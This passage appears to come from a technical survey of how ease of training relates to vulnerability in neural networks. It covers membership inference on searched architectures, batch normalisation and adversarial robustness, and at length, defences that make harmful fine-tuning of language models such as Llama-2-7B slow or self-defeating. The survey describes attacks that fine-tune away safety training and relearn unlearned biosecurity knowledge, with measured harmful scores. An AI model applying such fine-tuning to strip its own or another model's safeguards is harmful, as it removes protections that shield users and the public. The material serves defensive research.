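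Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Cell-Based NAS Architectures*, identify a likely reason. Pang's published code selected images that the model classified with very high confidence, so the test did not represent the data as a whole. When Huang's team compared ten searched and ten hand-designed networks on four datasets without this selection, they reached the opposite conclusion. In one CIFAR-10 test where the attacker saw confidence scores, nine of the ten searched networks leaked less than every hand-designed one.

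The searched networks usually overfitted less, which would explain the result. But some of the apparent privacy came from networks that hadn't finished learning. Five of the searched networks reached only 66 to 80 per cent accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training data, while the hand-designed networks reached almost 100. This is odd because the searched networks were supposedly selected for fast training. The other five had gaps of 19 to 24 points between training and test accuracy, similar to those of VGG and DenseNet and smaller than those of the remaining hand-designed networks.

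One of the searched networks came from TE-NAS, a method by Chen, Gong and Wang that uses the NTK condition number $\kappa$ to choose designs. It tended to leak more than the other searched networks, as expected under the hypothesis. But it is only one network, and it fitted its training data completely, while five of the other nine did not.

Huang and colleagues also attacked 2,678 accurate designs from a larger collection, and the attacks' AUCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.88. They trained six kinds of statistical model to predict the AUC from the architecture, and the best explained only 13 per cent of the variation. Better methods might explain more, but a score computed from the architecture alone may miss most of what determines leakage.

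The gap between training and test accuracy doesn't fully explain the leakage, however. Liu and colleagues matched both accuracies within each pair of models and still found more leakage from those trained on high-value data and from the pre-trained ones. They measured the share of training images that an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of new ones. Random guessing would identify 0.1 per cent. When the attacker used the model's confidence as the signal, pre-training raised the share from 0.05 to 0.21 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 0.13 to 0.75 per cent on TinyImageNet.

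These numbers are small. For the CIFAR-10 model trained on 1,180 high-value images, the share was 0.16 per cent, or about two images. In every pair, the model that leaked more was also sharper, so sharpness fits the membership results better than the extraction results. But on PubFig83, a model trained on 3,000 high-value images was flatter than one trained on the full set and still leaked more. It was also more overconfident and had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, so ordinary overfitting alone could explain the extra leakage.

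## Can a model be protected by making harmful fine-tuning slow?

In harmful fine-tuning, an attacker trains the victim model itself, starting from its released weights, rather than training a copy as in model extraction. Model immunisation changes the weights before release to try to make the model hard to train on harmful data. One version relies directly on a trainability measure, the condition number of the Hessian.

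### The attacker trains the victim

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, simulated an attack through a fine-tuning service. They trained the language model Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, mostly school mathematics problems. Afterwards they measured the harmful score, the percentage of its answers to malicious prompts that a moderation model flagged as harmful. The score was 2.1 when all the examples were harmless, 10.7 when 50 were harmful, and 23.9 when 200 were.

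Harmful fine-tuning is the clearest case for the hypothesis that ease of training makes a model vulnerable. A fine-tuning attacker, unlike an evasion attacker, changes the weights to lower a loss, which is what trainability describes. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Self-Destructive Language Models* that existing defences don't address a model's "trainability" on harmful data.

But the trainability that matters here is narrower than the kind Pang and colleagues studied. It depends on the harmful data and the released weights, so it can differ between two models with the same architecture. It also concerns how quickly a model learns something harmful, whereas the fine-tuning tests described earlier measured how much existing skill aligned language models lost.

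### Defining an immunised model

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, give a precise definition for a simple case. The model is a feature extractor followed by a linear layer. The attacker leaves the extractor alone and trains a new linear layer by gradient descent, which is called linear probing. The extractor is itself linear, a square matrix $A$ that turns an input $x$ into features $A^Tx$. With a squared-error loss, the Hessian for the new layer is, up to a constant,

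$$H(A) = A^T K A, \qquad K = X^T X$$

where $X$ holds the inputs of the task. Let $\kappa_H(A)$ be the condition number of this Hessian on the harmful task and $\kappa_B(A)$ the condition number on the benign task for which the developer trained the model. With $I$ standing for no extractor at all, the model is immunised if

$$\kappa_H(A) \gg \kappa_H(I), \qquad \kappa_B(A) \le \kappa_B(I)$$

and the best achievable loss on the benign task stays about the same. The extractor must therefore make the harmful task much harder to learn than it would be from the raw inputs, without making the benign task harder.

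The labels do not appear in $K$, so a harmful task and a benign one that use the same inputs with different labels have the same condition number for any extractor. This could be a serious limitation for language models, where complying with a request and refusing it are different outputs for the same input.

### Which tasks can an extractor separate?

Zheng and colleagues argue that immunisation depends on the angle between the two datasets' singular vectors, the directions in which their inputs vary. Suppose each input consists of two numbers and each dataset's $K$ has singular values of 100 and 1, so both tasks start with a condition number of 100. An extractor that shrinks the benign data's main direction tenfold lowers the benign condition number to 1. Its effect on the harmful task depends on the angle between the datasets' main directions.

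| Angle | Harmful condition number before | Harmful condition number after |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100 | 1 |
| 45° | 100 | about 2,600 |
| 90° | 100 | 10,000 |

At 0°, the extractor helps both tasks equally. At 90°, it shrinks the direction in which the harmful data already varied least, so the imbalance becomes a hundred times worse.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that no extractor can serve both purposes if the singular vectors line up perfectly and in the same order. But this also depends on the singular values. If those of the harmful data are 4 and 1 instead, the same extractor at 0° raises the harmful condition number from 4 to 25 and lowers the benign one from 100 to 1. Their formula for the Hessian's singular values is also not always correct. If the extractor only rotates the inputs by 45°, the formula can give 50.5 for both singular values, although a rotation leaves them at 100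 and 1.

A more complete rule compares how much the two datasets vary in every direction. If $x^TK_Hx$ is always between $m$ and $M$ times $x^TK_Bx$, then

$$\kappa_H(A) \le \frac{M}{m}\,\kappa_B(A)$$

for any invertible extractor. $M/m$ is 1, 2,600 and 10,000 in the three rows of the table, and 25 in the example with singular values of 4 and 1. Immunisation is therefore limited by how differently the harmful and benign inputs are distributed. An attacker whose data resemble the benign data will find the model almost as easy to train as an ordinary user does.

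### Two penalties and their results

To find a suitable extractor, Zheng and colleagues add two penalties to the usual training loss:

$$R_{\text{well}} = \frac12\Big(\sigma_{\max}^2 - \frac1p\sum_i \sigma_i^2\Big), \qquad R_{\text{ill}} = \frac{2}{\frac1k\sum_i \sigma_i^2 - \sigma_{\min}^2}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the Hessian, $p$ is its dimension and $k$ is the number of nonzero singular values. $R_{\text{well}}$, which is applied to the benign task, is zero when all the singular values are equal, so minimising it evens them out. $R_{\text{ill}}$, which is applied to the harmful task, shrinks as the smallest singular value falls further below the rest.

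A small enough gradient step on either penalty alone is guaranteed to move the condition number in the intended direction if the largest or smallest singular value is unique. The guarantee doesn't cover both penalties and the training loss together. $R_{\text{ill}}$ also depends on the Hessian's scale, so multiplying the Hessian by 10 makes this penalty 100 times smaller without changing the condition number.

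The experiments used harmless stand-ins for harmful tasks. On house-sale data, the benign task was to predict the size of the lot and the "harmful" one was to predict the sale price. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits provided a benign and a harmful task. Zheng and colleagues then tried two deep networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 and a ViT (an attention-based image classifier). The harmful task was to recognise either models of car or the country where a photograph was taken. The table shows the factor by which immunisation multiplied each condition number. The last column is the harmful factor divided by the benign one, calculated for each run and then averaged, so it can differ from the ratio of the averages.

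| Model and harmful task | Harmful factor | Benign factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, house prices | 18.9 | 0.05 | 356 |
| Linear, digits | 6.3 | 0.15 | 70 |
| ResNet-18, cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| ResNet-18, countries | 3.3 | 0.40 | 8.7 |
| ViT, cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 34.5 |
| ViT, countries | 20.9 | 0.70 | 41.3 |

Zheng and colleagues judge success by the ratio, but a high ratio can come mostly from making the benign task easier. On the house data, a simpler method that optimised the two condition numbers directly had a ratio of 93, yet it made the harmful condition number only 1.5 times larger. Using $R_{\text{ill}}$ alone made the harmful condition number 90 times larger, but it also made the benign one 72 times larger, so the model became hard to train on either task.

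The protection was weakest in the ResNet-18, where a factor of 2.4 would make an attacker train for only a little over twice as long. The network's accuracy on ImageNet also fell from 68.2 to 62.4 per cent. The ViT had much larger factors for harmful training, and its accuracy rose by about one point. On the car images, the immunised versions of both networks learned more slowly than the versions produced by the other methods.

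The condition numbers for deep networks are also approximate, because Zheng and colleagues estimated them from groups of 100 images. Each group can show the curvature in at most 100 directions, but a ResNet-18 has 512 features. They didn't test language models, or attackers who retrain the extractor as well as the final layer.

### Slow weights do not always mean slow learning

The case for using the condition number rests on a bound for gradient descent on a strongly convex loss:

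$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac1\kappa\right)^t \|w_0 - w^*\|^2$$

where $w^*$ is the best set of weights. A large $\kappa$ makes the right-hand side shrink slowly. But this is only an upper limit, so the weights may approach $w^*$ much faster. Nguyen and colleagues therefore call a large condition number necessary but not sufficient for slow training.

Distance in weight space can also mislead. In the earlier bowl with curvatures of 100 and 1, suppose both weights start one unit from the minimum. The first step removes 99 per cent of the loss but only about half of the squared distance. The remaining error is in the flat direction and hardly affects the model's predictions. Zheng and colleagues used this squared distance to show that immunisation slowed training on the house data, so their result may overstate how long an attacker would need to get a useful model.

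Nguyen and colleagues add a second requirement, that the harmful loss should have a small gradient around the released weights. They call such a region a plateau. It must not simply be the bottom of the harmful loss, where the gradient is also small. For a strongly convex loss $F$ with minimum $F^*$ and smallest curvature $\sigma_{\min}$,

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla F(w)\|^2 \ge \sigma_{\min}\,(F(w) - F^*)$$

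If the loss is 2 above its minimum and the gradient has length 0.1, $\sigma_{\min}$ can be at most 0.0025. A plateau far above the minimum must therefore have very little curvature in some direction. High curvature in another direction prevents the attacker from crossing the plateau with large steps.

Their method, BECON, penalises the drop in harmful loss that one short step of harmful training would cause. To worsen the conditioning without computing a Hessian, it also splits a batch of harmful examples into smaller groups and widens the gap between the lengths of the groups' longest and shortest gradients. The squared length of the longest gradient gives a lower bound on an estimate of the largest curvature, and that of the shortest gives an upper bound on the smallest non-zero one. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B when 200 of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful.

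| Training before the attack | Harmful score (%) | Accuracy on mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| With worse conditioning | 20.1 | 15.0 |
| With a plateau | 10.4 | 15.1 |
| With both (BECON) | 3.7 | 15.4 |

Worse conditioning alone lowered the harmful score by about 4 points, and the plateau alone lowered it by 13.5. Adding worse conditioning to the plateau lowered the score by a further 7 points, as expected if conditioning works mainly by limiting the step size. BECON adjusts a rough substitute for the condition number, so these results don't directly test the effect of conditioning. Across three language models and three kinds of harmless data, BECON had the lowest harmful score in eight of nine comparisons with other defences.

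The theory explains these results only loosely. It assumes a strongly convex loss and plain gradient descent on the full dataset, and neither assumption holds for language models. Developers usually train them with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Making every gradient ten times smaller would slow plain gradient descent but barely change Adam's steps.

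When the attacker had the weights and trained only on harmful data, the harmful score rose from 1.0 per cent after 5 epochs to 52.5 per cent after 100. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it". BECON also made the model less accurate on some ordinary tasks. Accuracy fell from 76.3 to 71.7 per cent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 59.0 to 55.3 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, though it rose on a test of truthfulness.

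BECON can also protect unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model. Nguyen and colleagues applied a standard unlearning method to a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing would score 25 per cent. After three epochs of retraining on the removed material, accuracy rose from 26 to 51 per cent without BECON and stayed at 26 with it. With 60 retraining examples, accuracy was 63 per cent without BECON and 36 with it.

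Other researchers have tried to protect unlearned models by moving them to flatter regions of weight space, which seems to contradict the advice to increase curvature. The plateau result suggests how both could help, since a small gradient slows the first steps of an attack. But an attacker can take larger steps in a region that is flat in every direction, so flatness alone may offer little protection.

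### A slower route to the same solution

The condition number describes how fast gradient descent moves, but an attacker cares about where it can end up. Zheng and colleagues point out that an invertible extractor doesn't change the best achievable benign loss, and the same algebra applies to the harmful task. Suppose the best harmful classifier on the raw inputs has weights of 3 and 2. If the extractor shrinks the first input tenfold, weights of 30 and 2 give exactly the same predictions. The harmful solution works just as well, but gradient descent takes longer to reach it.

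How much poor conditioning slows harmful fine-tuning depends on the optimiser as well as the task. On a bowl-shaped loss, Newton's method, which corrects each step for curvature, reaches the minimum in one step whatever the condition number is. Newton's method is impractical for large networks, and the approximations used instead are less effective, so poor conditioning may still slow an attacker in practice.

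*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) distinguishes strong resistance, in which a model never becomes harmful however long the attacker trains it, from weak resistance, in which enough training may make it harmful. A large but finite condition number can provide only weak resistance. On a strongly convex loss, the bound above guarantees that gradient descent with a suitable step size eventually gets as close to the harmful solution as the attacker wants.

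*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines this limit in more detail. It focuses on $L$, the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, because a larger $L$ forces an attacker to take smaller steps. For a convex loss, the number of steps that guarantees the best gradient method will reach a given loss grows with $\sqrt L$, so making $L$ a million times larger raises that number about a thousandfold. This too is a number of steps that is enough, so raising it doesn't prove that every attacker needs that many.

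The method, SpecDef, enlarges the largest singular values of a few weight matrices and compensates elsewhere in the network so that the outputs stay the same. This resembles the earlier example of the two-weight network, which became about 50 times sharper without changing its predictions. Even with singular values a billion times larger, a language model's scores on standard benchmarks changed by at most about one point.

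Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on Llama-3.1-8B with five learning rates. Without protection, harmful fine-tuning pushed the model's harmful score above 60 per cent within 40 to 293 steps on average. When SpecDef multiplied singular values by a million, every run collapsed, leaving the model much worse at predicting text and with a harmful score of 2 to 4 per cent. SpecDef also worked on GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model, with a multiplier of 10,000 but not 1,000. Smaller multipliers sometimes sped up training, so the number of steps doesn't always rise with curvature.

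SpecDef slows training on all data, including harmless data, so it doesn't meet Zheng and colleagues' condition for the benign task. A developer who uses it gives up much of the benefit of releasing weights that others can adapt.

Rosati and colleagues' main result is a proof that a sufficiently knowledgeable attacker can undo a broad class of methods for controlling training speed, including SpecDef, with a linear overhead in model size. They therefore conclude that slow training may stop a user who removes a model's safeguards by mistake, but gives little security against someone determined to remove them. They recommend looking for defences that do more than control speed.

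Redundancy in large models is a further problem. According to *Safety Anchor*, it creates many internal routes to harmful behaviour, so a defence that blocks some of them can leave others open. The paper's own defence instead constrains the last step of the model's computation. Similarly, a condition number measured at the released weights gives little information about routes that start at those weights but soon move away from them.

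### Traps and long training runs

In linear probing with a squared-error loss, the Hessian is the same everywhere, so poor conditioning lasts for the whole attack. In a deep network, however, the Hessian changes as the weights move. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* (2025) therefore objected to methods based on the condition number, because poor conditioning at the start does not guarantee that the protection will last.

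The paper instead proposes a trap, a minimum where harmful training stops while the harmful loss is still high. The training objective uses the local shape of the loss to predict how much several steps of harmful fine-tuning would lower it, and limits that reduction. The paper also introduces Relative Fine-Tuning Deviation to measure whether protection lasts. Across several pre-trained networks and datasets, the trap did better on this measure than methods that only change curvature, and it preserved accuracy on the main task.

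A defence that slows harmful fine-tuning has to hold for as long as the attacker trains, and real fine-tuning can run for thousands of updates. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers typically test defences against a fixed amount of training, although an attacker with the weights can continue for longer. *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* (Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of methods that simulate only a short attack.

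Their method, CLAMP, aims to make harmful training contractive, which means that each update is smaller than the one before. If every update is at most $c$ times as long as the previous one, with $c$ below 1, then after an update of length $u$ the weights can move no further than

$$u\,(c + c^2 + c^3 + \dots) = \frac{c\,u}{1-c}$$

however many steps follow. With $c = 0.9$, this is nine times the length of the last update, and with $c = 0.99$ it is 99 times. CLAMP simulates a limited number of attack steps, bounds the progress that could follow, and adjusts the released weights to minimise the total. It also shapes the curvature along the directions in which harmful training would lower the loss, without computing a Hessian.

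Protecting a model with a contractive region almost reverses the original idea of making harmful fine-tuning slow. With a fixed step size, gradient descent updates can shrink to at most 0.9 times their previous size in every direction only if the condition number is at most 19. A contractive region is therefore well-conditioned, and training settles quickly. The model is protected because training settles close to the released weights, where the model is still bad at the harmful task. A developer who used a high condition number as evidence of immunisation would wrongly judge such a model to be unprotected.

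Sarker and colleagues report that CLAMP withstood long training runs in image classification, generative models and autoregressive models (which predict one item at a time, as most language models do), while still allowing harmless fine-tuning. But the contraction is local, so the bound holds only while the weights stay in the region where updates keep shrinking, and a different optimiser or dataset may produce different updates.

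Some defences for language models use another kind of trap, in which harmful training damages the model. Wang, Zhu and Wang's SEAM makes such training reduce the model's general ability. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets the trap during safety training, so that persistent attempts to reverse the model's alignment gradually destroy its command of language. Harmless fine-tuning does not trigger it. An attacker may lower the loss on harmful data and still end up with a useless model. Trainability measures would not detect this protection, because they describe how quickly the loss falls, not whether the model keeps its other abilities.

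*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) found that immunisation does not reliably protect a model when an attacker departs from the conditions the developer anticipated, so all these methods still need independent testing.

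## What happens to vulnerability when trainability is changed on purpose?

Networks differ in many ways at once, so the best way to test whether ease of training causes vulnerability is to change one component and repeat the attack. Pang and colleagues changed the DARTS cell, and other researchers have changed batch normalisation, skip connections and the optimiser. Adversarial training makes a network more robust, so it can be used to test the reverse, how robustness affects trainability.

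### Deeper cells without skip connections

Architecture searches tend to favour wide, shallow cells, so Pang and colleagues rewired the DARTS cell to make it deeper. In a second variant they kept the original depth but replaced the skip connections with 3×3 convolutions, and in a third they made both changes. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, as percentages except for the AUC.

| Cell | Evasion, easy case | Evasion, hard case | Backdoor success | Accuracy lost to backdoor | Membership AUC |
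|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DARTS | 100.0 | 86.7 | 99.9 | 2.7 | 0.562 |
| Deeper | 88.3 | 72.7 | 90.4 | 4.6 | 0.534 |
| No skip connections | 93.0 | 75.0 | 98.8 | 3.0 | 0.531 |
| Both changes | 82.0 | 65.6 | 84.2 | 4.6 | 0.527 |

Both changes made these attacks less effective. Greater depth also made the network considerably harder to copy, and removing skip connections helped a little more. But both changes, especially greater depth, increased the damage from poisoned labels.

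Pang and colleagues didn't remeasure loss smoothness or gradient variance on the altered cells, so their experiment shows that the cell's design affects vulnerability, but not that trainability is the reason. Judging by Shu and colleagues' results, the deeper cell would train more slowly, but replacing the skip connections with convolutions would barely affect training speed. Yet that replacement alone cut hard-case evasion by 12 points. It also added weights to the network, because skip connections have none.

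The evasion results come from 1,000 images, so a fall of 21 points is far too large to be sampling error. But the attack took only seven steps in the hard case, and it may have needed more on the altered cells. The membership result is weaker because the fall from 0.562 to 0.527, measured on 1,000 training images and 1,000 new ones, is only about twice its standard error. Huang and colleagues' criticism of how the test selected images also applies here.

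### Batch normalisation eases training and increases fragility

Batch normalisation is a standard component of image classifiers that rescales each feature inside the network:

$$\hat z = \frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{s^2 + c}}$$

Here $z$ is the feature's value for one image, $\mu$ and $s^2$ are its mean and variance over the current batch, and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network then applies an adjustable scale and shift. After training, it uses stored averages for $\mu$ and $s^2$.

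The inventors of batch normalisation thought it helped training by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) disputed this and found that it makes the loss smoother in weight space. Both the loss and its gradient change more slowly as the weights move, so training can take larger steps. Later work defended the original explanation, and the question remains open. If smoothness in weight space causes vulnerability, adding batch normalisation should make a network easier to attack.

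Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) reported in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* that batch normalization lowered robustness to small adversarial perturbations and to noise by double-digit percentages on five datasets. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) compared the same architectures with and without it in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*. The table shows the architectures' percentage accuracy on clean images and under PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 1/255.

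| Dataset and network | Clean, without | Clean, with | PGD, without | PGD, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG-11 | 95.4 | 96.3 | 83.2 | 77.5 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 95.8 | 96.4 | 82.8 | 80.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 90.1 | 92.5 | 70.5 | 63.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.9 | 93.7 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 92.2 | 95.6 | 49.3 | 36.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 71.6 | 76.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Batch normalisation raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy in every row. Benz and colleagues also tested three alternatives that normalise over different groups of values. In all 28 comparisons between a normalised network and the same network without normalisation, the normalised one was less robust. In six of them it was also less accurate on clean images, so a trade-off with accuracy can't fully explain the loss of robustness.

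Gradient masking is also an unlikely explanation. Benz and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a nearby point. Throughout ordinary training, this similarity was higher in networks without batch normalisation. PGD should therefore have had more reliable gradients to follow on those networks, yet it did less damage to them. The networks without batch normalisation were also more robust to random noise, which involves no search, though they were less robust to fog and changes in contrast.

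Batch normalisation is therefore the best evidence so far that making a network easier to train can make it easier to attack. But its effects contradict the mechanism Pang and colleagues proposed, in which smoothness carries over from weight space to input space. Batch normalisation appears to smooth the loss in weight space while making the input gradient less consistent.

The division by $s$ could explain both effects. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.01 across images, normalisation magnifies it about a hundredfold. This makes its variance similar to that of other features, which improves the conditioning of the next layer's weights, but it also magnifies any change an attacker makes to the feature. This explanation fits Galloway and colleagues' observation that their results agree with a theoretical analysis in which batch normalisation causes exploding gradients.

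Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, study networks with normalisation between linear layers that have orthogonal weights. The linear layers only rotate or reflect their input, so they can't magnify anything. The paper proves that the network's worst-case magnification still grows exponentially with depth, so some pairs of almost identical inputs produce outputs that are far apart.

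The proof relies on inputs that vary in only a few directions, as the rows of pixels in a simple image tend to. Noise that adds new directions should therefore do more damage than equally strong noise confined to the existing ones. Soleymani and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing images) and CIFAR-10. The theorem applies less directly to a deployed classifier, which normalises with stored averages, because the theorem's network recalculates the normalisation for each input.

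They also prove that, for the worst possible weights, the output's sensitivity to the weights can grow exponentially with depth. Training may never go near those weights, so this need not contradict the 2018 finding that batch normalisation smooths the loss. A component can thus worsen $L$ when it is measured over all possible weights, yet make training easier in practice.

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that networks without batch normalisation were more robust but noticeably less accurate and harder to optimise, so removing it isn't an easy defence. Complex designs such as DLA, one of the hand-designed networks in Pang and colleagues' study, may not train successfully at all without batch normalisation.

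### Skip connections and the flow of gradients

A skip connection adds a block's input $x$ to its output $r(x)$, so in one dimension the block's derivative is $1 + r'(x)$ instead of $r'(x)$. If $r'(x)$ is 0.1 in each of 20 blocks, the gradient shrinks by a factor of $10^{20}$ without skip connections and grows by a factor of about 7 with them.

*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2018) found that very deep networks without skip connections had chaotic loss surfaces, while similar networks with skip connections had much smoother ones. Pang and colleagues cite *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) as evidence that skip connections also help attackers. That paper found that adversarial examples made on a ResNet transfer better when the attacker gives more weight to the gradient that flows through the skip connections. However, the ResNet in this attack is the surrogate used to make the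 examples, not the model being attacked.

For victims, there is some theory about networks before training. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023), in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, study very wide networks with random weights. The most that an attacker can move the output is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\beta\,\omega^{D/2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the perturbation, $\beta$ depends on how the attacker and the defender measure distance, and $D$ is the number of layers. Without skip connections $\omega$ equals $a$, the average factor by which a layer multiplies the squared size of a signal. With them it equals $1 + a$. If $a$ is 1 and there are 20 layers, adding skip connections multiplies the limit by 1,024. But a network with skip connections can start from much smaller weights. With $a = 0.05$, the factor $\omega^{D/2}$ is only about 1.6, so the extra sensitivity depends on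 the starting weights as much as on the connections.

The altered DARTS cells remain the more direct evidence. Replacing their skip connections with convolutions made the networks harder to attack, but nobody has separated the effect of the changed gradients from the effect of the added convolutions.

### Could slow training be the cause of vulnerability?

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, argue that networks are vulnerable because poor conditioning leaves them only partly trained. This is nearly the opposite of Pang and colleagues' hypothesis.

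Their example is a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of the animals, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest hummingbirds. The presence of a beak varies less but separates all of them. In logistic regression, the curvature of the loss along a weight depends on the variance of that weight's feature. The high variance of wing length therefore limits the step size, so the beak's weight grows slowly. If the standard deviation of wing length is ten times larger, the beak's weight needs on the order of 100 times as many steps.

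Training can look finished long before then. Suppose a positive score means "bird", and a hummingbird has a wing value of −0.5 and a beak value of 1. With weights of 1 on the wing and 0.55 on the beak, its score is 0.05. The answer is right, but an attacker can change it by lowering both values by just over 0.03. If training continues until the beak's weight is 5, the score is 4.5 and the attacker has to lower both by 0.75.

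The problem is hard to detect from the loss. If a share $\nu$ of the animals overlap in wing length, the loss falls quickly to roughly $\nu\ln 2$, or 0.035 for a 5 per cent overlap, and then falls slowly. If there is no overlap, wing length alone is enough to classify the animals, and the slow feature doesn't matter. The proofs cover logistic regression and two-layer linear networks.

In an earlier version, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024), Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for 1,000 epochs without adversarial training. They used Adam with and without KFAC, a method that approximately corrects each step for curvature. Training loss was almost zero after about ten epochs and test accuracy hardly changed afterwards, but accuracy under PGD attack kept rising, and it rose faster with KFAC. With a perturbation limit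 of 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, that accuracy reached about 80 per cent on MNIST and 40 per cent on Fashion-MNIST for the KFAC networks. Haldar and colleagues quote 3.5 per cent from earlier work for an ordinarily trained MNIST network. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of Adam, again without adversarial training, gave about 60 per cent at a limit of 8/255, compared with the 47 per cent they quote for adversarial training.

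These figures probably overstate robustness. The main experiments used only PGD, and Walter and colleagues' rescaling experiment showed that PGD can fail just because a network is very confident. Continuing to train a network that already fits its data tends to make it more confident, so PGD may have failed here for the same reason.

When Haldar and colleagues repeated the experiments with batch normalisation, longer training brought no improvement. They attribute this to batch-normalised networks tending to give all training examples similar margins instead of maximising the smallest margin. The result is harder to explain if overconfidence alone defeated PGD, because the normalised networks might then have benefited as well. Testing with a gradient-free attack such as Square would help show whether overconfidence was responsible.

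Even if the improvement is real, it may not apply to every slowly learned feature. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the features a network learns late tend to be fragile, and Benz and colleagues conclude that networks learn mainly robust features before fragile ones. In the bird example, the slow feature is robust because the classes differ so much on it. An attacker who can change each feature by $\varepsilon$ can make a feature indicate the wrong class if the gap between the classes is less than $2\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, that threshold is about 0.063, so a beak coded as 0 or 1 is safe, but a faint texture that differs by 0.04 between classes is not. Better convergence should make a network more robust if the features it has yet to learn resemble the beak, and less robust if they resemble the texture.

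### Adversarial training makes the loss harder to optimise

Adversarial training changes robustness directly, so researchers can study its effect on trainability. Haldar and colleagues suggest that it improves conditioning, because perturbations spread the data out along low-variance directions. In practice, however, it converges much more slowly than ordinary training.

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, explain why. Let $F_\varepsilon(w)$ be the loss on the worst perturbations within a limit $\varepsilon$. If the ordinary gradient has Lipschitz constant $L$ in weight space, the adversarial gradient satisfies

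$$\|\nabla F_\varepsilon(w) - \nabla F_\varepsilon(w')\| \le L\,\|w - w'\| + 2\varepsilon L_x$$

where $L_x$ limits how fast the weight gradient changes with the input. The second term doesn't shrink as $w'$ approaches $w$, so the gradient can jump. This happens when a tiny change in the weights makes a completely different perturbation the worst one.

A model with one weight shows how a larger attack can make training fail. Its loss on a single input $x = 1$ is $\ln(1 + e^{wx})$, which falls as $w$ decreases. If the attacker can move $x$ by 0.6, the worst input is 0.4 when $w$ is negative and 1.6 when it is positive. The slope of the loss then jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at $w = 0$, but both slopes are positive, so training still moves $w$ in the right direction. If the attacker can move $x$ by 1.2, the slope jumps from −0.1 to 1.1. The lowest loss is then at $w = 0$, where the model ignores its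 input, so training produces a useless classifier.

ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbation limits of up to 8/255 showed milder versions of the same problem. With larger limits, the gradients were smaller at the start of training and the networks took longer to leave their starting region. The gradients were still large at the end of training, and the largest Hessian eigenvalues were higher. Moving the weights along the most curved direction considerably changed the worst-case perturbations and raised the robust error, while moving them in a random direction changed little. This is another reason to distrust contour plots along random directions.

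This is a problem for any study that mixes ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The robust ones will tend to have sharper losses and slower training, so trainability will correlate with vulnerability. But the robustness requirement causes the slow training, and making an ordinary network train slowly wouldn't make it robust.

Making adversarial training easier can improve robustness. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues raised the perturbation limit gradually from zero during training. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 42.7 to 44.3 per cent under AutoPGD and from 49.4 to 50.3 per cent under the Square attack. On MNIST with a limit of 0.4, accuracy under Square rose from 80.4 to 83.2 per cent. These gains are small, but they are the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

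### Which deep networks can learn to be robust?

Kumano and colleagues derive conditions under which adversarial training can work. In a network without skip connections, the squared gradient changes by a factor of about $a$ at each layer, and so by about $a^D$ over $D$ layers. Training fails if $a^D$ is too small. If training can still work after a ten-thousandfold reduction, $a$ can be as low as 0.16 with 5 layers but must be at least 0.63 with 20.

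Adversarial training steadily shrinks the weights, and $a$ shrinks with them. A deep network's gradients can therefore be stable at the start and vanish during training. The weights shrink faster with a larger perturbation limit and more slowly in a wider network. With skip connections, the factor at each layer is $1 + a$, which never falls below 1, so the gradients don't vanish.

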